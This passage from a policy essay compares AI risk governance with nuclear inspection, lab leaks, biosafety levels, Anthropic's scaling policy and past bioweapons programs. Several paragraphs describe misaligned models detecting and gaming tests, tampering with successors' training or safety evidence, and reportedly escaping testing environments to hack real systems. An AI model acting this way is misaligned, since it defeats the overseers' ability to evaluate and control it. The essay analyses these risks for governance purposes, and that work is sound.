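Reactor safety is a closer fit, because regulators trying to prevent accidents like the one at Chernobyl in 1986 have to ask whether a plant will behave as its operators expect. Wasil notes that the IAEA also sets safety standards, and that its Incident and Emergency Center shares information in a nuclear emergency and helps countries ask for assistance. He suggests a similar body to keep crisis channels open between countries and make sure that AI developers have emergency plans. Some studies in Hatz's review adapt other tools from nuclear power, such as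 rules for reporting near-misses, or laws that make a plant's operator liable for an accident and require it to carry insurance.

Unlike a reactor, a misaligned model might behave well during a test because it recognized the test, much as a government might install dummy fuel before inspectors arrive. The danger would be unintended by any person, as in an accident, but concealed, as in cheating. Testers could borrow from both sides of the IAEA's work by looking for danger in systems that everyone is using as intended and by refusing to rely on evidence that the system under test can fake.

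Some proposals already apply the methods of nuclear non-proliferation to the risk of losing control of AI. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute when Wasil wrote, had suggested an "island", a highly secure facility where a joint international laboratory would research superintelligence while governments banned such research everywhere else. Wasil argues that governments would then need inspectors to find unauthorized projects, and sees this as the main reason to study the IAEA. As with nuclear inspections, the inspectors would look for rule-breakers, but the ban would exist largely because the scientists on the island did not yet know how to control a superintelligence.

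The island resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal Report more than the agency of 1957, since it has an international body do the dangerous work itself. It also shows that people who borrow a nuclear design can address more than misuse. Wasil mentions both deliberate attacks and AI systems that subvert human control as reasons for international coordination, and OpenAI's leaders named superintelligence in the title of their proposal. In discussions of treaties, the nuclear comparison seems to have drawn attention to loss of control at least as often as it has drawn attention away from it.

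Wasil thinks an island might last 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on international tensions, technical breakthroughs and how much countries spend on verification and enforcement. In the LessWrong thread on Kaplan's figures, participants discussed Plan A, a scheme to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. One participant concluded that if frontier models need less compute than the scheme's designers had thought, secret projects become easier and any pause has to be shorter.

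## COVID-19, the lab-leak debate and biosafety levels

COVID-19 is a different kind of precedent from Hiroshima, which was an attack, and from nuclear inspections, which look mainly for governments that cheat. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or from a laboratory, but US intelligence agencies, including those that favor a laboratory origin, judge that nobody developed it as a weapon. The pandemic can show how many people a biological attack might kill. If it began with a leak, it is also an example of well-meaning experts losing control of something dangerous.

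For decades before the pandemic, laboratories had set their precautions according to the danger of their work. Anthropic adapted that system for AI models in 2023 but had dropped much of its version by 2026.

### COVID-19 as a yardstick

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, has a threshold for AI systems that could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In a footnote to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic explains that it means weapons whose consequences could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

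How many deaths that implies depends on the counting method. Governments have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). Many victims were never tested, so statisticians also compare deaths from all causes with the number expected in normal years. The WHO used this method to estimate 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. *The Economist*'s model, which covers a longer period, gives a central estimate of roughly 27 million. A weapon that killed ten million people would therefore exceed COVID-19's death toll only by the first count. Anthropic's word "consequences" could also include harms other than death, such as closed schools and lost income.

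The COVID-19 footnote sets a much higher threshold than the company's original one. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. The two definitions serve different purposes, since the footnote applies only to new kinds of weapons and a separate threshold covers known ones. But no chemical attack has come close to killing millions, so in practice the footnote singles out contagious diseases.

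Anthropic's footnote uses COVID-19 to indicate the scale of a future attack, although the pandemic was probably an accident of some kind. Any suggestion of terrorism comes from the threshold, which is about weapons, and not from COVID-19 itself.

### The odds of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* collected forecasts of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Participants also estimated how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, gained certain abilities, and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

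The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if LLMs gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. An OpenAI model matched such a team within months of the survey, years before most participants had expected. With protections on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the experts' estimate fell back to about 0.4 percent.

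The number of expected deaths added by the increase of 1.2 percentage points depends on the size of the epidemic. At 100,000 deaths, the survey's minimum, the increase adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. At 15 million, close to the WHO's estimate for the first two years of COVID-19, it adds 180,000. A regulator who assumes an epidemic the size of COVID-19 could overstate the survey's result by a factor of 150, because most epidemics that pass the minimum might pass it only slightly.

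*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the research group GovAI, reaches a similar range using a different method. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, a fifth of COVID-19's reported toll. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar medians, but all were highly uncertain.

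The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the experts' judgment once, in the follow-up *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Participants predicted the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without LLMs. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices with only the internet would complete three core tasks, against 27 percent of those with an LLM. The actual figures were 7 percent for the internet-only group and 5 percent for the LLM group. Superforecasters came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts, and most participants then slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is better evidence of the experts' tendency to overestimate than of what current models can do.

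The baseline of 0.3 percent is also uncertain because it depends partly on where COVID-19 came from. "Human-caused" would ordinarily include a laboratory accident, although the institute presented its survey as being about bioweapons. If the pandemic began in a laboratory, people have already caused one such epidemic in the roughly fifty years since genetic engineering began, which would suggest a rate of about 2 percent a year. That is higher than the experts' figure with advanced AI. Neither one event nor zero events is a good basis for estimating a rate.

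### Where the virus came from

The case for a natural origin centers on the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild mammals. Michael Worobey and colleagues found in 2022 that the earliest known patients lived unusually close to the market, even those with no known link to it. Swabs that tested positive for the virus clustered in the part of the market where traders kept live animals. In 2024 Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues reported genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some stalls where investigators had also found traces of the virus. The first SARS virus, which reached people through the animal trade in 2002, is a close precedent.

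However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and officials removed the live mammals before anyone tested them. Doctors may also have looked hardest for early cases among people near the market, which would make the cluster look tighter than it was.

The case for a laboratory origin starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's leading centers for research on SARS-like viruses. The closest known relatives of the pandemic virus live in bats in southern China and Laos, well over 1,000 kilometers from Wuhan, and the institute's staff collected samples from such bats. In 2018 the institute took part in a grant proposal to add a furin cleavage site to bat coronaviruses. The pandemic virus has such a site, which helps it enter human cells, but its closest known relatives do not. The institute also did some of its coronavirus work at a fairly low level of containment.

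This evidence is circumstantial. The US defense agency that received the proposal rejected it, and furin cleavage sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses. No public evidence shows that the institute had the virus, or a near ancestor of it, before the outbreak. But China has not released the laboratory records that could show whether it did, so the lack of evidence is a weaker argument against a lab leak than it would be after an open investigation.

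Official assessments conflict. In 2023, the US National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned toward a natural origin with low confidence, while the FBI favored a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence. In January 2025, the CIA also favored a laboratory origin with low confidence, and that April the White House published a web page presenting the leak as fact. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 their country's foreign intelligence service had put the odds of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent. The WHO's scientific advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favored an animal source, but it could not properly investigate a leak or rule one out because China had not supplied the information it requested.

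The published scientific evidence favors a market origin, but outsiders have been able to analyze traces from the market and not the contents of the laboratory's freezers. Rule-writers can learn from the debate without knowing which side is right. Laboratory escapes have certainly happened, including the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk, and a plausible suspicion of another was enough to change American policy.

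### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 order

The gain-of-function research that worries governments consists of experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. The dispute about it is older than COVID-19. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hope such work will show which natural mutations to watch for. Critics think the risk of starting a pandemic far outweighs the value of this knowledge.

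In the summer of 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax to laboratories with weaker protection, wrongly believing they had killed it. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, but none fell ill. That October the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals, which examined only a handful.

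A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended other federally funded research of this kind until the new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended dozens of projects that summer, but the September deadline passed without a new policy.

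The US government controlled this research mainly by granting or withholding funding. That would work badly for AI, because private investors fund the leading companies. The order also directed officials to produce a strategy for research the government does not fund, and an AI regulator would most need to copy that part.

The argument over whether to do dangerous work to guard against the danger applies much better to AI. Anthropic warns in its 2026 policy that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". Defenders of gain-of-function research make a similar argument about preparing for pandemics. But a virologist who stops seldom has to worry that a competitor will release a more dangerous virus the next month.

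### A leak as a model for losing control

Deliberate attacks and laboratory leaks require different protections because an attacker intends harm, whereas a researcher who carries an infection home does so unknowingly. Vetting customers and refusing suspicious requests can stop an attacker. To guard against leaks, a laboratory needs sealed rooms, practiced routines, checks on whether its staff are sick, and honest records of its work.

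A lab leak resembles a developer losing control of its own model more than it resembles terrorism, because the danger arises inside a respected institution, before it has released anything, and may come from trusting a safety step that failed. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS after colleagues brought in samples they wrongly thought they had inactivated. Nine people fell ill and one died. An AI company could make a similar mistake by giving a model wide access to its systems after training that only seemed to remove a bad tendency.

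Some AI systems have already escaped on a small scale. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, recalls a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments. Some of them hacked into real systems while trying to carry out an objective. Nobody had asked them to break out, so these were cases of misalignment rather than misuse.

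The comparison fails in one important respect, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a virus cannot do. Tests on viruses can still mislead, since a strain that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, but virologists who doubt a test can use a better one. AI testers who do the same may find that the model recognizes the better test too. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot guarantee continued safety from misaligned models, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

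A model can also do harm without leaving the company that developed it. One danger described in Anthropic's policy is that a model widely used inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge their safety. A stored virus cannot influence how future storage is designed. Biosafety relies mostly on physical containment, which does little against a danger that works through the staff's own tools.

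AI is easier to handle in other ways. A developer can shut a model down, retrain it and examine its internal workings, while nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. That advantage would mostly disappear if the model had copied itself to servers the developer could not reach.

The lab-leak debate also shows why records matter, and this lesson applies to AI however much models differ from viruses. Years later, investigators cannot tell whether COVID-19 began with a lab accident, largely because they lack the records. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including suspicious behavior by employees and models. These logs would help an outside investigator only if the company handed them over.

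### How biosafety levels work

The CDC and NIH describe four biosafety levels in a manual first published in 1984. Each level adds precautions to the one below. At the first level, people work on open benches and wash their hands. The second restricts access and adds cabinets with filtered air for work that might create a spray. At the third, air flows inward so it cannot drift into the corridor, and staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors. At the fourth, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into airtight cabinets, and they shower before leaving.

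The level depends on the task as well as the organism. During the pandemic, for example, laboratories could run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. The manual is mostly advisory, and institutions make their own risk assessments. But an outside authority can halt work on the most dangerous pathogens, as the CDC did in 2019 at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with its wastewater treatment.

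Biologists distinguish biosafety, which protects people from germs, from biosecurity, which prevents the theft or misuse of germs. This is close to the distinction between misalignment and misuse in AI. Biosafety levels mostly concern biosafety, because they are meant to prevent accidents.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels. The two ladders compare as follows.

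| Level | Biosafety: what the laboratory handles | AI Safety Levels in 2023: what the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms that do not make healthy adults ill | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess |
| 2 | Moderate hazards, such as salmonella | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of much use |
| 3 | Germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy |
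| 4 | Often fatal germs with few treatments, such as Ebola | Undefined until the company reached level 3 |

Anthropic divided the dangers into deployment risks, which come from people using a model, and containment risks, which come from possessing one. Its examples of containment risks were a thief stealing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, and a model escaping by itself during internal use. So the original design covered both accidents and attacks, combining biosafety with biosecurity. A model would count as level 3 if it made deliberate catastrophes substantially easier, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

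Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its precautions were inadequate for its models' abilities. It acknowledged that the main weakness of the comparison was that biosafety's top levels are for germs that already exist, whereas the higher AI Safety Levels were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic likened writing them to "building the airplane while flying it". Its solution was to define each level before training models that reached the one below.

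Anthropic then loosened the scheme in stages. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term for sets of precautions. It also changed the test of self-copying from a trigger for level 3 to a "checkpoint" that called for more investigation, because it had decided that the abilities it first chose did not warrant such strict protection. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define each level in advance, reasoning that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be advanced in biology but unremarkable at hacking, so a single level could not describe both. That May, shortly before it activated the level 3 protections for the first time, it dropped the requirement that level 3 security stop sophisticated insiders.

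By then, a system designed for laboratory accidents had produced protections mostly against misuse. The level 3 measures included filters to block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, vetting of trusted users, and defenses against theft. The available tests may explain this focus better than the choice of biosafety levels as a model. Anthropic could measure what a chatbot knew about pathogens, but its first threshold for autonomy turned out to be too low.

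The last step came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe protections already in place, but it no longer lists fixed controls for future levels, which it had found "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not cause particular harms, but does not specify how.

### Why Anthropic gave up the ladder

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) blamed three problems. First, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and better models had appeared by the time they finished. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, it had set some higher standards that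 it could not meet alone. RAND, an American research institute, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Biosafety officers seldom face the first of these problems. They know Ebola is deadly because it has killed people, and they can look up the precautions other laboratories take. Anthropic had copied a table based on decades of infections, but had no comparable record of harm from AI.

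Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the rewrite and had helped devise such policies in 2023, went further in explaining the change. He thought meeting the standards expected at level 4 within a couple of years would have required a pause or something close to one, possibly lasting years. Anthropic's staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that no model had reached the threshold. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and considered it bad for honest risk assessment.

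He also doubted that it would help for one company to pause alone. A company may be unable to show that its model is safe without being able to show others that it is dangerous, so he expected a company that paused to look alarmist and some competitors to treat the pause as an opportunity. He says these policies were meant to push companies into better precautions, try out measures that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

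In his view, the policy worked best where its targets were ambitious but achievable. To meet level 3, many departments worked together to make it hard to get dangerous questions past the filters, and he doubts they would have done so otherwise. The effect on security was mixed, since staff disagreed about what the standard required and may have neglected more ordinary protections. The goals for level 4 were so remote that they didn't help anyone decide what to do next. He still sees a place for fixed lists of controls where people understand what works. For higher levels, he prefers something closer to drug regulation, in which a company has to argue that its product is safe.

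### Objections to version 3

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, started with a rather negative view of the change but came to see it more favorably. Their main worry is that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have drawn scrutiny by breaking the promise, or credibly warned everyone else by keeping it. A report that admits the risk is high and explains why the company is going ahead anyway will not have the same effect.

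Anthropic's promise was weaker than many people believed. The company had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable. But the first version let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it had bound itself, and that some people now trust its other commitments less.

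They also fear that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the retreat without adopting what replaced it. If the problem is that no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should have lobbied harder for rules that bind them all. It could also have made more commitments that depended only on itself, such as minimum spending on safety.

Anthropic has replaced the ladder with regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but nonbinding goals. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund value both documents, and would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would not honor. But Anthropic sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a model above a very high threshold and omits important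 information. Otherwise, they review it only if Anthropic chooses or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it. Reviews requested by the trust may stay private.

One early result supports Karnofsky's case for achievable goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. It compared the system with the outside hackers it had been paying to do the same job. That goal concerned misuse, where success is fairly easy to measure.

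### The new policy's first hard test

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. The policy defines this as a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly caused by automation. If a normal year of more computing power and better algorithms made training 9 times more effective, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times more effective, the equivalent of two normal years. Deciding whether this threshold has been met takes far more judgment than looking up a germ's biosafety level in a manual. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

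METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers of that assessment therefore lack important evidence, somewhat as the WHO's advisers on Wuhan did, though METR saw the evidence itself.

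Under the old policy, reaching a threshold like this could have obliged Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky had argued that this discouraged the company from admitting it had reached one. Nine months after dropping the pause requirement, Anthropic admitted it had. This is consistent with his argument, but a simpler explanation is that its models had improved.

On November 30, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January to better protect them against theft and improve their alignment, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No rule required either step, although Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

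The delay weakens the claim that a company without a binding promise will never stop. It also casts some doubt on Karnofsky's fear that stopping alone would be punished. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent. But six weeks is much shorter than the pause Karnofsky had in mind, and investors may have been reacting to other news. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants Congress to slow every company at once. He has suggested that the law make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying.

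## The Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo biological weapons programs

Rule-writers can use COVID-19 to picture how much damage a virus could do. To judge whether anyone could do such damage on purpose, they have to look at past attempts to build biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran the largest known program, which killed dozens of people by accident. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive program outside any government. Aum became famous for releasing nerve gas, but its biological attacks apparently killed nobody.

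### A ban and a secret program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then expanded its program. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was disguised as a civilian industry and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

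Western governments learned the size of the Soviet program mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet biologist, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a program ten times larger than those governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, the program's second-ranking scientist, confirmed this after he left for the United States in 1992.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) review in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. She found that central planning, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to focus on following procedures, and sometimes to fake results. Egert concludes that neither superpower got what it wanted from its program. But the Soviet program failed only by a demanding standard. Eden points out that, despite its inefficiency, it produced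 hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, a figure that comes from a defector. It also stayed largely hidden for 15 years.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. A maintenance worker had removed an air filter, and nobody replaced it before production resumed, according to UTMB, a medical school in Texas. UTMB counts at least 66 deaths, and another common count is at least 68. Many more people would have died if the wind had not been blowing away from the city center.

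Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. American analysts reviewed satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, according to the National Security Archive, but they could not visit the site. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that investigated in the city.

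The team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. Tainted meat would not have caused deaths in that pattern. President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted, 13 years after the leak, that the military was responsible.

### Why the Convention has no inspectors

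The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors like those who check nuclear material. The reasons in 1972 were largely political, since the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory and Western governments, which saw little military use for biological weapons, settled for a ban they could not check. A country that suspects another of breaking the Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation there.

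Member countries spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories.

Biological weapons programs are also harder to inspect than nuclear ones. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says policymakers wrongly think about biological weapons the way they think about nuclear ones. A nuclear bomb needs material that is rare and expensive to make, and the equipment for making it is specialized and easy to recognize. Equipment for growing germs is sold openly because hospitals and vaccine makers need it.

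Counting vials is also a weak check on a pathogen stockpile. If a laboratory declares ten vials and inspectors find ten, the match proves very little, because a scientist could have grown an eleventh from a drop of the first. Counting works better for plutonium, since an extra kilogram can't be grown from an existing sample. Trained AI models are more like the vials because they can be copied.

Still, these difficulties are only part of the explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, which also have peaceful uses. In 1995, UN inspectors with unusually strong powers got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons program, partly by noticing that the country had bought far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce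 the biological convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might help spot suspicious purchases, but governments would still have to let someone investigate them.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money and its failures

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that one of its leaders estimated its wealth at about $1.5 billion. The money came from donations, expensive courses, computer shops, restaurants and extortion. Asahara had long predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. He decided to bring about the apocalypse after the group ran for parliament in 1990 and won hardly any votes.

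Aum Shinrikyo recruited many young scientists and engineers but few biologists. The head of its biological program had done doctoral research on viruses, but the sect worked mainly with bacteria. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts by the sect to spread germs or toxins in an urban area. One member nearly drowned in a tank of supposedly deadly poison but showed no sign of illness. Bleek thinks the sect probably never had a dangerous organism, and that other obstacles would have stopped it if it had.

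Police missed a chance to discover Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program in 1993. Neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. Bleek concludes that governments should treat a failed attack as a warning, because the sect kept trying and nobody punished it for the early attempts.

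The sect had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the home of three judges who were hearing a lawsuit against the sect, and killed seven people. On March 20, 1995, others released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Olson counts 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital treatment. Later counts put the deaths at 13 or 14. The sect knew that police were about to raid it, and Olson says the aim that morning was to kill as many officers as possible.

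After Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts failed, Asahara decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting time on it.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts this as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in those four decades. In a 1984 attack in Oregon, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave 751 people food poisoning, but nobody died.

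The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared them unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist before clearing him.

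The University of Maryland's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* treats the matter as settled and describes the sender as an extremely well-trained researcher at the country's leading biodefense facility. If that is right, he needed no help from a chatbot, so a chatbot that refused to answer dangerous questions would not have stopped him. Vetting staff and tracking samples would have been better protections. Anthropic similarly recommends that, once models can automate research, AI developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with full access, up to the chief executive, could not use their models to cause a catastrophe.

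Aum's attack and the letters persuaded many Americans that terrorists would soon use such weapons to kill on a large scale. Several senior figures predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, according to the Maryland review, but none occurred.

### Skill or information

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that these failures occurred because the hard part of making a biological weapon is knowing how to do the work. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing a task and cannot easily put it into words. She describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year at a New York laboratory learning one step of an experiment. He mastered it there but couldn't repeat it back home, possibly because the water was different.

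Even leading scientists had to learn weapons work from the beginning. Virologists at a new Soviet institute in the 1970s needed about five years, with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American program told an interviewer that they had needed about two decades. When she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said it would be easy. But when she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he kept thinking of things they would have to know, and finally admitted that it was not so simple.

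Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that hidden programs have the most difficulty because they restrict the flow of knowledge. People who could solve a problem may not know that a colleague has it. Leaders also choose staff for loyalty, as in South Africa's program, where a dentist ran one of the facilities. Aum lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention.

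A 2011 study by CNAS, a Washington think tank, reached similar conclusions about Aum from interviews and correspondence with the sect's former leaders. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary who led the study, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while trained chemists can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). That would explain why the sect killed people with sarin and not with germs. But Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, thinks that Aum's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task and that a later group might be less inept.

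In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is not much of a barrier, because the elements of success in technical work can be put into words that AI models can supply. They questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task relevant to making viruses, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already help a motivated person develop a biological weapon.

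One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb. This is weak evidence about biology if Danzig is right about how chemistry and biology differ. Anders Breivik, the best-known Norwegian bomber of this kind, also advocated anthrax attacks in his manifesto, but Bleek notes no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium. Accurate answers from a model also fall far short of showing that a novice could do the work.

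Some of the disagreement comes from treating tacit knowledge as a single thing. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) distinguishes knowledge that people could write down but haven't, physical skills, and the shared knowledge of a team of specialists. A model trained on enough laboratory discussions could plausibly supply a lot of the unwritten knowledge, and the OpenAI model that matched a team of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting seems to have done so. A model can't do the physical work, but it can help someone identify what they are probably doing wrong. One model can also answer questions in many specialties, but it is harder to say whether that replaces a team that has worked together for years.

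Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to "scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". So the company agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that expertise is the obstacle, but disagrees with her about whether a model could remove it. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities using the model. Aum had more money than this team and less relevant training. In the fall of 1994 it tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers, and a sufficiently good model might have been the best available substitute for them.

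Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not rule out that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. She objects to people who go from seeing no danger to seeing complete danger whenever a new tool appears, as she says they did with gene editing, and wants estimates of how much a tool would help a particular user. Iraq and Libya both bought centrifuges for enriching uranium and left them in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. She makes the same point about the drug-design system that generated designs for chemical weapons in 2022. The researchers made none of the weapons, and many promising molecules fail when chemists try to turn them into drugs.

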